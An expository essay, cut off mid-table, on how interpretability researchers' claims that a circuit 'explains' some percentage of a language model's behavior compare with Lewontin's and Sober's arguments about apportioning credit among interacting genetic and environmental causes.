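# Dividing credit for a neural network's behavior among its interacting parts

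## What it means to say a circuit explains 70 percent of a behavior

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal workings of neural networks produce their behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field. Much of the work is a search for circuits. A circuit is a set of parts inside a network, and the connections between them, that researchers consider responsible for one behavior, such as making a verb agree with its subject. It is usually a small fraction of the network and rarely reproduces the behavior exactly, so researchers say it "explains" or "recovers" 70, 80 or 95 percent of what the whole network does.

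These percentages carry real weight in research. *GKnow* (2026), which examines how language models handle gender, looks for the smallest circuits that recover at least 80 percent of a model's original performance. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one on a single task. At a target of 70 percent the ordinary model gets by with fewer connections. At 90 percent it needs 4,000 against the other's 1,000. (The paper declines to call anything below 85 percent a circuit at all.)

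Saying that a circuit explains 70 percent of a behavior suggests that credit for the behavior can be divided into portions. In 1974 the biologist Richard Lewontin argued that dividing credit between genes and environment this way is meaningless when the two interact. The parts of a neural network also interact, but whether his argument applies to them depends on what researchers measure when they report "70 percent".

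### Transformers, circuits and ablation

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. The model gets from the text to the scores through the residual stream, which is a long list of numbers at each token position. Each list starts as a code for the token and its place in the text, and the rest of the model adds to it.

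Each layer of the model adds to the stream in two ways. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. An MLP block, a small network of simple units or neurons, transforms the information at a single position. In the notation that Arora, Wu and colleagues use in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the stream after layer i is

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

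where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(i) the output of its MLP block. After the last layer the model converts the stream into logits. A component is any part that researchers can intervene on separately, usually an attention head, an MLP block or a single neuron. The plus signs make the components look independent, but they aren't: each one computes its output from what earlier components have already written into the stream.

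The best-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

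The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others pass this on to steer attention away from the repeated name, and three "name movers" (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) copy the remaining name to the output. In these labels, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. The circuit also contains two heads that make the right answer less likely, and eight backup heads that take over the copying when the name movers stop working.

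To establish any of this, researchers have to ablate components, which means replacing their outputs with something uninformative. They can't just remove a component, because later components need some input. The replacement can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the component's output on another prompt. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". A head ablated this way still conveys that a name is due, but it no longer conveys which name.

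To make the percentages precise, let N be the set of all components under study and S any subset of N. The value function v(S) is the measured behavior, here the average logit difference, when the components in S work normally and all the others in N are ablated. So v(N) is the score of the intact model, and v(∅) is the score when every component in N is ablated. The researcher chooses what goes into N. Wang and colleagues chose the attention heads and left the MLP blocks on throughout.

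The value function for n components is a table with 2ⁿ entries. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a closely related table for 14 heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For each of the 16,384 possible selections of heads, they replaced the selected heads' outputs with outputs from a prompt with a different answer, and recorded how often the model switched to that answer. A full table for all 144 heads would need about 2 × 10⁴³ entries, while most papers calculate their percentages from three or four.

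### The 87 percent of 2022

Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their circuit C and found that the average logit difference fell 13 percent, from 3.56 to 3.10. They wrote that the circuit achieves 87 percent of the model's performance. To their knowledge, their 2022 study was the largest end-to-end attempt so far to reverse-engineer a natural behavior in a language model, and the 87 percent figure became a reference point for later work.

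The calculation is v(C) / v(N). It leaves out v(∅), so it credits the circuit with whatever score the model would get with every head ablated. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) subtracts that baseline from both the numerator and the denominator. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, adopted the same correction so that 0 always means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 always means it matches the intact model's score. Practice still varies, and *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, divides the probability that a circuit gives to the right word by the probability that the full model gives it, without subtracting a baseline.

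The two calculations agree only if v(∅) is zero or the circuit already matches the full model. For the 2022 measurement, v(∅) should be close to zero. Only attention heads move information between token positions, so once they all output averages, the prediction at the end of the sentence doesn't depend on which names came earlier. Since the names are picked at random, neither should have a higher logit on average. Another kind of ablation can give a very different baseline. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, replaced the output of every head in GPT-2 small with its output on an altered prompt. They measured an average logit difference of −3.55, which means the wrong name had the higher logit on average. The intact model's average on their prompts was +3.55, an equal margin for the right name.

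With a baseline like that, the choice of formula matters a lot. O'Neill and Bui also tested a random selection of 40 heads, which scored −2.23. Dividing that score by the full model's 3.55 gives a recovery of −63 percent, while measuring both scores from the baseline gives +19 percent. The 26-head IOI circuit scored 4.11 in the same experiment, or 116 percent by the first formula and 108 percent by the second. Both formulas can give shares below 0 or above 100 percent. The circuit alone outscores the full model if the ablated components would on balance have lowered the score.

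### Three different claims

The phrase "explains X percent of the behavior" can stand for at least three quantities.

The *share recovered* is the fraction of the behavior that remains when only the circuit works normally:

[v(C) − v(∅)] / [v(N) − v(∅)].

Papers usually call this faithfulness, and Marks and colleagues describe it as the proportion of the model's performance that the circuit explains.

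The *share lost* is the fraction that disappears when only the circuit is ablated:

[v(N) − v(N without C)] / [v(N) − v(∅)].

Arora and colleagues report the same information the other way round. Their "completeness" is the fraction that survives the ablation, so that a perfect circuit scores 0, and the share lost is one minus their figure. (Wang and colleagues use "completeness" for a more demanding test, in which the circuit and the full model must stay alike whichever of the circuit's heads one knocks out of both.)

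A model is more confident on some prompts than on others, and the *share of variance* measures how much of that variation the circuit's own scores track. Researchers also report variance percentages for activity inside the network. Marks and colleagues, for instance, report that their sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a sum of a few simpler features, miss 1 to 15 percent of the variance in that activity.

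A small invented example shows how far apart the three can lie. Suppose a model with some circuit C gives these logit differences on four prompts:

| Components working normally | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (∅) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Only C | 3.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| All except C | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| All (N) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

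The share recovered is (3.8 − 1.0) / (5.0 − 1.0), or 70 percent. The 2022 calculation, 3.8 / 5.0, would give 76 percent. The share lost is (5.0 − 4.0) / (5.0 − 1.0), or 25 percent. The share of variance is the squared correlation between the "Only C" row and the "All" row, or 10 percent. This is the fraction of the full model's variation that a straight-line prediction from the circuit's scores would capture.

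So a paper could report that this circuit explains 70, 25 or 10 percent of the behavior without making an arithmetic error.

The gap between 70 and 25 comes from the rest of the model. With C ablated, the remaining components still recover 75 percent by themselves. Add the circuit's 70 and the total is 145 percent of the behavior, which is a strange thing for shares to do. In general the share recovered equals the share lost only when

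v(C) + v(N without C) = v(N) + v(∅),

that is, when the circuit and everything else simply add up. In the table the left side is 7.8 and the right side 6.0. The difference is an interaction: the joint effect of the two groups is smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

The 10 percent arises instead because the circuit's scores barely follow the full model's from prompt to prompt, even though the circuit does well on average. On prompt 1 it scores nearly twice as high as the whole network, and on prompt 4 less than half as high. This happens with real circuits too. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the IOI circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual prompts. A match on one prompt is also weak evidence that a circuit works like the full model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery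 of LLMs* (2026) points out that the circuit can compute a very different function and happen to give the same result on that input.

### Being enough and contributing most

A share recovered of 70 percent means that the circuit can reproduce 70 percent of the behavior with everything else ablated. People tend to hear "the circuit explains 70 percent" as the broader claim that 70 percent of the behavior came from the circuit, which this result doesn't support.

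Wang and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the two readings differ completely. A model contains two identical, separate circuits and answers correctly if either one works. Each circuit alone recovers 100 percent of the behavior, but ablating either one causes a loss of 0 percent. Both figures are correct, but neither measures how much each circuit contributed to the answer when both were running. If the model instead needs both circuits at once, each alone recovers nothing, and ablating either one causes a loss of 100 percent.

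More than one circuit can be sufficient for the same behavior. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller IOI circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer, and by their measure it came about as close to the full model as their main circuit did. *GKnow* reports that a circuit extracted for one gender task recovered more of a second task than the second task's own circuit did. A high share recovered therefore shows that a circuit is one sufficient set of components, but it is weak evidence that the circuit is *the* mechanism.

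The share lost looks closer to what people mean by contribution, since it measures what the behavior loses without the circuit. But it can be too low when other components compensate for the missing ones. After Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. It can also be too high, because removing any sizable piece of a network does damage that may have little to do with the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compared ablating each circuit with ablating a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types. They also tested each task with other tasks' circuits ablated. For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, this lowered accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own circuit. A large share lost can thus come from components that the model needs for nearly everything.

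The two measures sometimes agree. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B score nearly perfectly on both for subject-verb agreement. The model keeps nearly all of the behavior when only those neurons vary with the input, and loses nearly all of it when only those neurons are held at their averages. It is therefore fair to say that they explain almost all of the behavior by either measure, at least for that task and that kind of ablation.

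The qualification matters because every value in these formulas depends on which components researchers put in N, what they substitute for the components' outputs, which score they take and which prompts they average over. For GPT-2 small, v(∅) was close to zero under one reasonable ablation and −3.55 under another. This raises the question of when these percentages describe the network rather than only the way it was measured.

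## Lewontin's argument that interacting causes have no separate shares

Geneticists faced a similar question about heritability, the fraction of a trait's variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences between its members. Lewontin addressed it in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, published in 1974 and reprinted with commentaries in 2006. He was commenting on two technical articles about human heredity, but he also had the psychologist Arthur Jensen in mind. As Steven Rose recounts in one of the commentaries, Jensen had argued in 1969 that IQ scores were about 80 percent heritable. Jensen inferred that the gap in average scores between black and white Americans must be genetic because environmental factors couldn't account for it.

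In *Diversity and its causes*, Shen and Feldman (2022) place Lewontin's paper in his long campaign against biological determinism and judge his reasoning still valid. In *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, Freese (2006) also thinks Lewontin's points are correct, and complains that many researchers still haven't absorbed them.

Lewontin most wanted to correct the mistaken belief that heritability limits what a change of environment can do. A trait can be 100 percent heritable in a population today and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. Otherwise, he pointed out, nobody could treat inherited metabolic disorders. He traced the mistake to the statistical method behind heritability percentages.

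### Telling causes apart and dividing an outcome

A doctor may want to know whether a patient's disorder comes from one rare harmful gene or from many ordinary genes together with the environment. These are alternative causes, so each patient belongs in one group or the other, and the answer can affect both treatment and the risk to future children. Lewontin considers this sensible to investigate, at least for disorders where the two groups exist.

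Everybody's height comes from both genes and environment, so asking how much comes from each is a different kind of question. Lewontin blames the "nature versus nurture" dispute on people who treated joint causes as alternatives.

Lewontin explains the difficulty with the example of a wall built by two men. If both men lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks and fairly say that one of them built, for instance, 60 percent of the wall. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can still measure the volumes of mortar and bricks, but it would be absurd to treat their ratio as the ratio of the men's contributions, because every part of the wall needed both men.

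Lewontin claims that when causes interact, nobody can assign quantities to the separate causes of an individual event. The problem is conceptual, so better data wouldn't help. He thinks it makes no more sense to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes than to say what proportion of a plant's height comes from fertilizer and what proportion from water.

### From an outcome to its variance

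Scientists have a standard way around this, which is to divide the *variation* in an outcome instead of the outcome itself. They no longer ask how much of one person's height is genetic. They ask how much of the spread of heights in a population goes with differences in genes, and how much with differences in environment. The technique is the analysis of variance, and Lewontin writes its model as

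Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + error.

Y is one individual's value for the trait and μ is the population average. G is the average deviation from μ among everyone with the same genotype, and E is the average deviation among everyone in the same environment. GE is the interaction, which is what remains for a particular combination of genotype and environment after accounting for G and E. The error term covers everything else, including measurement mistakes. If genotypes and environments are independent, the variances of these terms add up to the total variance, so each term can be assigned a percentage of it.

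Lewontin objects that this replaces the original question with a different one. The equation holds for any data, since GE and the error are defined as whatever makes the two sides balance. It also measures genes and environments only through their effects on the trait. Anyone planning to improve the environment needs to know whether it hardly varied or varied a great deal without these genotypes responding, but a small environmental share could mean either.

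His main objection is that each cause's share depends on the other cause. G is an average over whatever environments the population lives in, and E is an average over whatever genotypes it contains.

An example with simple numbers shows how strong this dependence can be. Suppose the outcome is g × e, where g is some genetic quantity and e an environmental one. The two are independent and each has a variance of 1. In one population g averages 1 and e averages 3. Write g = 1 + a and e = 3 + b, so that a and b are deviations from the averages. Then

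g × e = (1 + a)(3 + b) = 3 + 3a + b + ab.

The term 3a is the main effect of g, meaning its effect averaged over all values of e. Its variance is 9. The main effect of e is b and the interaction is ab, each with variance 1. The total variance is 11, so g accounts for 9/11 of it, or 82 percent, while e and the interaction account for 1/11 each.

If g averages 3 and e averages 1, the shares swap, even though the two causes work the same way as before. The share of g was large in the first population because e was large there, so a typical difference in g was multiplied by about 3. The table adds two more populations with the same function and the same variances.

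| Average g | Average e | Share of g | Share of e | Share of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 1 | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 49.75% | 49.75% | 0.5% |

When both averages are 0, neither cause has a main effect, even though together they fully determine the outcome. When both are 10, the interaction accounts for almost none of the variance, so a researcher could easily conclude that g and e add, although they multiply.

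### Norms of reaction

Lewontin wanted geneticists to instead study the norm of reaction, a table or set of curves that gives the trait for every combination of genotype and environment. In the example, it is the same function, g × e, for all four populations.

Two genotypes, A and B, might both grow taller in warmer conditions, with A taller in the cold and B taller in the heat, so that their curves of height against temperature cross. If all temperatures count equally, neither is taller on average. But if the population lives mostly in the cold, an analysis of variance will show a strong genetic effect and very little interaction. Someone who relied on that result and moved the plants somewhere hot would see the ranking reverse.

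Lewontin plotted older data on how well fruit fly larvae of different genotypes survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few genotypes did badly at every temperature, but most varied, and many of their curves crossed. In *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*, Cromie, Lo and colleagues (2026) measured the growth of 9,344 yeast strains, descended from eight founders, on ten different media. For a gene called *WHI2*, the versions from two of the founders increased growth relative to the other versions on four of the media and reduced it on three, so whether those versions are good for growth depends on the medium.

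Lewontin acknowledges that norms of reaction cannot be measured for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same genotype in a range of environments. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, thinks Lewontin's diagrams make the task look easier than it is even in principle. The difference between two fields may come from several unknown factors, which may differ between crop varieties, but a single axis such as temperature suggests that "environment" in an analysis of variance corresponds to one measurable thing.

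The norm of reaction also shows that a cause's share of the variance need not equal the amount of variation that would disappear if the cause stopped varying. Lewontin attributes to Jensen the natural but mistaken view that they are equal. In the first population above, the main effect of e and the interaction together account for 2 of the 11 units of variance, so on that view 9 units should remain if everyone had the same e. But the outcome would then be g times a constant, and its variance would be e². That is 9 if we hold e at its average of 3, but only 4 if we hold it at 2. If we hold it at 4, one standard deviation above average, the variance is 16, so removing a source of variation has increased the total.

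To predict such a result, we need to know the norm of reaction, the current mix of genotypes and environments, and the level at which we plan to fix the cause. Once we know these, we don't need the variance shares.

These problems become much milder if the causes add. When the outcome is g + e, an extra unit of g adds one unit to the outcome whatever the value of e, in every population. Lewontin accepts that in this case the analysis of variance describes how the causes work, and says that the distributions of genotypes and environments become irrelevant. The distributions still change the percentages, though not the effects. If g and e both have a variance of 1, each accounts for half of the total. If the variance of e rises to 4, its share rises to 80 percent, though a unit of e still adds one unit to the outcome.

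### Four routes to additivity

Since the method depends so heavily on additivity, Lewontin looked at why scientists are so ready to assume it. He found four routes.

Lewontin calls it a prejudice to claim that, without evidence either way, Occam's razor favors the additive model and separate effects will nearly always explain most of what we see. He argues that in a changing system, the separate effects may be large at first and then fade as the system approaches equilibrium, until interactions predominate. Additive genetic variance fades this way under selection. He admits that he doesn't know exactly how this applies to genes and environments, so his reply shows that additivity isn't a safe default, but not that it is usually false.

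Others defend additivity as a first approximation, like the first terms of a Taylor series, which replace a complicated function with a straight line near a chosen point. Lewontin accepts the comparison but observes that the line is reliable only near that point. In the g × e example, the coefficients of a and b in "3 + 3a + b" (3 and 1) are the function's slopes at one population's average, and a population with a different average has different slopes.

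According to Lewontin, it is partly circular to test for interaction, find little, and conclude that the causes add, because a population living in a narrow range of environments will usually show far less interaction than exists over the full range. Wahlsten's *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction* (1990) adds that the standard test has much less power to detect interactions than main effects, so a study needs a substantially larger sample to find them. Researchers in some fields, including human behavior genetics, commonly used a non-significant result to justify an additive model. In the last row of the table, the interaction accounts for half a percent of the variance, and all but very large studies would probably miss it.

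Wahlsten also warns against transforming data to get rid of interactions. If g and e are positive, taking logarithms turns g × e into log g + log e, which is additive. The logarithm can be a reasonable scale, but the resulting percentages describe variation in the logarithm of the outcome. A farmer who sells corn by weight can't use them to divide the weight among its causes.

Finally, Lewontin says some people assume additivity because it suits them. His example is Jensen's sketch of how IQ might respond to richer environments. In it, the better genotypes score higher in every environment, and the differences grow as environments improve. Lewontin says that there was no evidence for these curves and that they served to discredit spending on schools as a way to reduce inequality. The lack of evidence is the better objection, since Jensen's motives have no bearing on the true curves.

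Lewontin accepted that the analysis of variance has some legitimate uses. It can help predict how fast selection will change a population, and sometimes help reconstruct past selection, if geneticists also separate the additive part of the genetic variance from the rest. He considered both uses academic and suggested that his colleagues "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities".

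### Why genetic variance is mostly additive

Many geneticists would say that Lewontin gave up on additivity too soon. Additive genetic variance is the part of genetic variance that we can capture by giving each gene variant a fixed effect and adding the effects up. *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008) reviewed evidence from livestock, laboratory animals and people, and found that this part typically makes up more than half of all genetic variance, and often close to 100 percent. The paper is about how genes combine with one another, whereas Lewontin wrote about how genes combine with environments, but the statistical issue is the same.

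Hill and colleagues draw some of their evidence from twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half, so if gene effects add, identical twins should resemble each other twice as closely. Across 86 traits in Australian twins, the average correlations were 0.58 for identical pairs and 0.29 for fraternal pairs. A shared upbringing would make the ratio smaller than two and interactions between genes would make it larger, so the two effects could in theory cancel out. Hill and colleagues think that unlikely, and I think most readers would agree, given such a close match across so many traits.

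*Open problems in human trait genetics* (2022) likewise treats a later analysis of nearly all twin studies published between 1958 and 2012 as strong support for the additive model.

The additive share isn't always close to 100 percent. *Dominance is common in mammals and is associated with trans-acting gene expression* (2023) examined pigs, rats and mice for dominance, which occurs when one copy of a gene variant doesn't have half the effect of two. Dominance made up about a quarter of the genetic variance in the traits where it was appreciable.

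Even a very high additive share is little evidence of how the genes work, as Hill and colleagues show. They consider two genes, each with two variants, B or b and C or c. The trait is high in individuals with BBCC or bbcc, low in those with BBcc or bbCC, and halfway between in everyone else. The effect of B therefore depends completely on C. If all the variants are equally common, the additive share of the genetic variance is zero. But if each gene usually has one rare variant, as they expect in natural populations without selection, the expected additive share is 87 to 92 percent, depending on population size.

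The reason is that when almost everyone carries the same variant of C, a change in B does almost the same thing to everyone. *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* (2024) gives the general formula. Leaving out interactions among three or more genes, the average effect of variant j is

aⱼ + 2 Σ pₖ (aa)ⱼₖ,

where aⱼ is the variant's own additive effect, pₖ is the frequency of another variant k, (aa)ⱼₖ is the interaction between the two, and the sum runs over all the other variants. The "additive" effect thus already includes interactions, weighted by how common the other variants are. In the g × e example, likewise, the average effect of a unit of g was simply the average of e. Hill and colleagues draw a conclusion that Lewontin could have written: if genes do interact, a variant's effect may differ widely between populations, and a significant result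 in one may not show up in another.

In *Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, Huang and Mackay (2016) reversed the usual order of fitting. The usual method first fits the best straight line to the number of copies of each variant, and only the remaining variance can count as dominance or interaction. When they fitted a pattern of dominance first, it captured most of the genetic variance even in simulations where the genes were purely additive. A pattern of pairwise interaction also did so when fitted first.

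They then tried this on real data for human height. They guessed which variants were dominant and paired variants at random, yet both patterns accounted for somewhat more of the variation than the additive model did. By the usual reasoning, this would show that additive gene effects are unimportant for height. Huang and Mackay reject that inference along with the usual one, because the order of fitting largely determines the size of the share in each case. They would still use the classical method to predict how closely relatives resemble each other and how a population responds to selection. Lewontin also allowed the second use, so the papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Although a high additive share is good evidence that an additive model will predict well in that population, it is poor evidence that the causes act separately.

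In the yeast experiment, Cromie and colleagues found that genetic differences accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the variation in growth, but additive effects accounted for only 38 to 76 percent. They searched for interactions between pairs of chromosomes on each medium, and in 57 percent of cases the strongest interaction was statistically significant. These interactions typically explained just 1.5 percent of the variance beyond the additive effects, and allowing the genes in their models to interact hardly improved the predictions. Interactions were common, but most were weak by this measure, and the ones they modeled don't explain most of the variation left over by the additive effects.

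### Northcott's measure of causal strength

The philosopher Robert Northcott agrees with Lewontin about variance but thinks we can still measure how strong a cause is. In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (2008), whose title uses the common abbreviation for analysis of variance, he defines the strength of a cause C as

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W).

E is the size of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is some alternative level, and W stands for the background conditions, which stay the same in both terms. As in a controlled experiment, we change one thing and measure the difference it makes. E depends on both C₀ and W, so a cause has no single strength.

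Northcott illustrates this with invented data on plants of three breeds, each grown with three fertilizers. The effects are perfectly additive, and fertilizer accounts for 97 percent of the variation in height. A third of the plants now get each fertilizer, and a third belong to each breed. Suppose that, for the same money, a farmer can either give the best fertilizer to 40 percent of the plants or switch them all to the best breed. The fertilizer would add 3 units to the average height and the breed would add 5, so the farmer should change the breed, even though it accounts for only 3 percent of the variation. If the budget instead allows half the plants to get the best fertilizer, or two thirds to be of the best breed, the farmer should choose the fertilizer, which would add 7.5 units while the breed would add 2.5. This criticism goes further than Lewontin's, because it shows that variance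 shares are a poor guide to action even when the causes don't interact.

Northcott also doubts the doctrine that we can't compare genes and environment in a single individual. His earlier paper, *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006), considers a corn plant 145 cm tall. Without genes there would be no plant, so relative to having none, its genes have a strength of 145 cm. Its environment has the same strength relative to interstellar space, where the plant would die at once. The two strengths differ when the alternatives are more ordinary. The plant's fertilizer made a difference of 45 cm compared with the average of the other two fertilizers, and its strain 7.5 cm compared with the average of the other two strains.

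So Lewontin was too quick to say that no quantities are available for an individual case. The available quantities measure the difference a cause makes, which the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes from how much it contributes. Genes and environment get 145 cm each, and their joint strength is also 145 cm, not 290, so these quantities aren't portions of the plant's height. Lewontin's objection to dividing the height into a genetic part and an environmental part still stands.

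Northcott gives another invented case in which the causes interact strongly. A farmer has an old greenhouse and an old strain of plant, and can afford to replace only one of them. The yields are:

| | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Old strain | 4 | 6 |
| New strain | 8 | 2 |

The new strain alone would raise the yield by 4 and the new greenhouse alone by 2, so the farmer should buy the new strain. In an analysis of variance, however, the strain has no main effect, because both strains average 5. The greenhouses average 6 and 4, and Northcott concludes that a farmer following this method would choose the new greenhouse.

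That is a little unfair to the method. The same averages show that the new greenhouse does worse overall, and the interaction accounts for 80 percent of the variation, which should warn anyone against relying on the main effects. Still, the farmer could not tell from any of these figures that the new strain is the better choice, but could see it at a glance in the table. The table also shows that if the farmer could afford both improvements and made them, the yield would fall from 4 to 2. There is no sensible way to divide that loss between two changes that would each have helped on their own.

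## When a transformer's parts add up and when they do not

Some joint causes do make separate contributions to an effect. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 1994, first published in 1988) begins with a particle that accelerates under both gravity and electricity. Physicists can say which is responsible for more of the acceleration, because they can calculate the gravitational force from the masses and the electrical force from the charges, and each force produces its own part of the acceleration.

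Sober splits the question of gravity's responsibility for the particle's acceleration into how much gravity contributed and how much difference it made. For the particle, the two answers are the same. Suppose gravity alone would give an acceleration of 6, and electricity alone would give 4 in the same direction. Together they give 10. Gravity contributed 6, and without it the acceleration would drop by 6.

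### Jane's height

Sober contrasts the particle with Jane, whose height depends on both her genes and her environment. Neither produced a separate length that we could measure and add to the other's. Sober imagines a world in which they did, where genes and environment each make "height particles" and a person's height is the number of particles in the stack. In that world, we could sort Jane's particles by origin, as we can count each bricklayer's bricks in Lewontin's wall, and find, for instance, that her genes contributed 100 cm and her environment 60 cm.

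Each of the two forces produces some amount of acceleration, and the particle's acceleration is the total. Jane's actual genes and environment lack such a common currency. When causes have one, the question of how much each contributed has a local answer, meaning one that depends only on facts about the individual case. Physicists can divide up this particle's acceleration without knowing anything about other particles.

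Sober argues that additivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a local answer. Suppose that replacing Jane's genes with a certain other set would make her 10 cm shorter in any environment, and that a poorer diet would make her 5 cm shorter whatever her genes. These effects add, but we can only use them to work out how tall she would be with different genes, not how many of her 160 cm came from the genes she has. Conversely, in the world of height particles, better food might cause genes to make more particles. Genes and food would then interact, but we could still sort Jane's particles and count them.

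How much difference Jane's genes made to her height depends on the alternatives, so it is not a local question. In a population where everyone has had her upbringing but the others have genes that make them 10 cm shorter, her genes make a difference of 10 cm. In a population where everyone has her genes but the others grew up on a poorer diet, her genes make no difference, and her diet explains why she is taller. Jane has the same genes, diet and height in both populations. Northcott's measure of causal strength depends on the alternative in the same way.

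Philosophers still debate whether causal contribution comes in degrees, and *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) revisits the question. The idea looks more promising for a transformer than for Jane, because a transformer's components do produce amounts of the same thing.

### Counting contributions in the residual stream

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream and, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), a layer's attention output is itself the sum of its heads' outputs. So just before the model produces its logits, the stream at the last token is

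r = c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ,

where c₀ is the token's own code and the other terms are the outputs of the heads and MLP blocks.

To get a logit, the model divides the stream by σ, the standard deviation of its entries, and takes the dot product with a fixed list of numbers for the token in question. (A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) For the IOI task, let d be the list for "Mary" minus the list for "John". Then, apart from a constant,

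logit difference = r · d / σ = c₀ · d / σ + c₁ · d / σ + … + cₙ · d / σ.

(The model also centers and rescales the stream in fixed ways, which we can build into d.)

Each term on the right is one component's direct contribution to the logit difference. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. It takes a single run of the model and no ablation, so it gives a local answer in Sober's sense. Some terms are negative, such as those of the two IOI heads that push against the right answer, but they can still be added to the rest, just as opposing forces can.

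Researchers can divide the sum more finely. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits each head's contribution according to the tokens it drew on. But the choice of unit can affect percentages. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), counting whole heads instead of the 64 channels inside each one raises attention's apparent share by two thirds. Regrouping terms can't change their sum, so the increase comes from how the share is calculated, not from the model.

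The weak point in the formula is σ, which depends on all the components. Suppose they together write 8 units in the direction of "Mary" and σ is 2, so the logit difference is 4. A head that wrote 2 of the 8 units gets a direct contribution of 2 / 2, or 1. Subtracting this head's output from the final stream leaves 6 units, but σ may fall too, say to 1.6, which makes the logit difference 6 / 1.6, or 3.75. The head's exact direct effect is then only 0.25, a quarter of what direct logit attribution gives it.

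In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages of text. On average, the attributed contribution differed from the exact direct effect by 49 percent of the effect's typical size. When they fine-tuned the model to work with a constant in place of σ, the error disappeared and the model's predictions became only slightly worse. In a comparison model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalization, the error was 58 percent.

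Some of that error may be harmless. Baroni and colleagues looked at the logit of the correct next word, and a change in σ can shift the logits of all words by the same amount, which doesn't affect their probabilities. A difference between two words' logits cancels any shift they share. Still, researchers hold σ fixed by convention because it makes the contributions add up to the total, which the exact direct effects generally don't do.

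### Contributions made through other components

Direct logit attribution credits a component only for what it writes directly to the output. In the IOI circuit, the name movers get credit because they write the name. Other heads, which Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads, steer the name movers away from the repeated name. These heads affect the output mostly by changing where the name movers attend, so the method misses most of their contribution.

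Counting only direct contributions can leave a component with no credit, even when it affects the model's output. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of why language models write the wrong sign in mathematics, found late attention heads in Google's Gemma with a direct contribution of zero. Ablating them still changed how strongly the model favored the sign it had written, because later MLP blocks used the heads' output.

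The method also tends to favor late components, which have fewer other components between them and the output. In the model that *Through the Looking Glass* examines, the later half of the layers gets about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the 16 highest-credited components from the later half changed 32 percent of predictions, only slightly more than the 29 percent changed by removing the top 16 from the earlier half.

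A head's direct contribution can even have the wrong sign. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that a later head may cancel what an earlier one wrote toward the answer, so a head that looks helpful does harm overall. It also notes that a head's output may become relevant to the answer only after an MLP block has transformed it, in which case no linear reading of the stream before that block would detect its relevance.

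So the final outputs share a currency, but each of those outputs is itself a joint product of earlier components. The attention mechanism creates one kind of interaction. An attention head gives each token it can see a weight, computes a value for each, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. Earlier components can influence the weights, the values or both. Suppose that, for the token that matters, one earlier component raises the weight from 0.1 to 0.9 and another raises the value from 1 to 5. The head then passes on:

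| | Value 1 | Value 5 |
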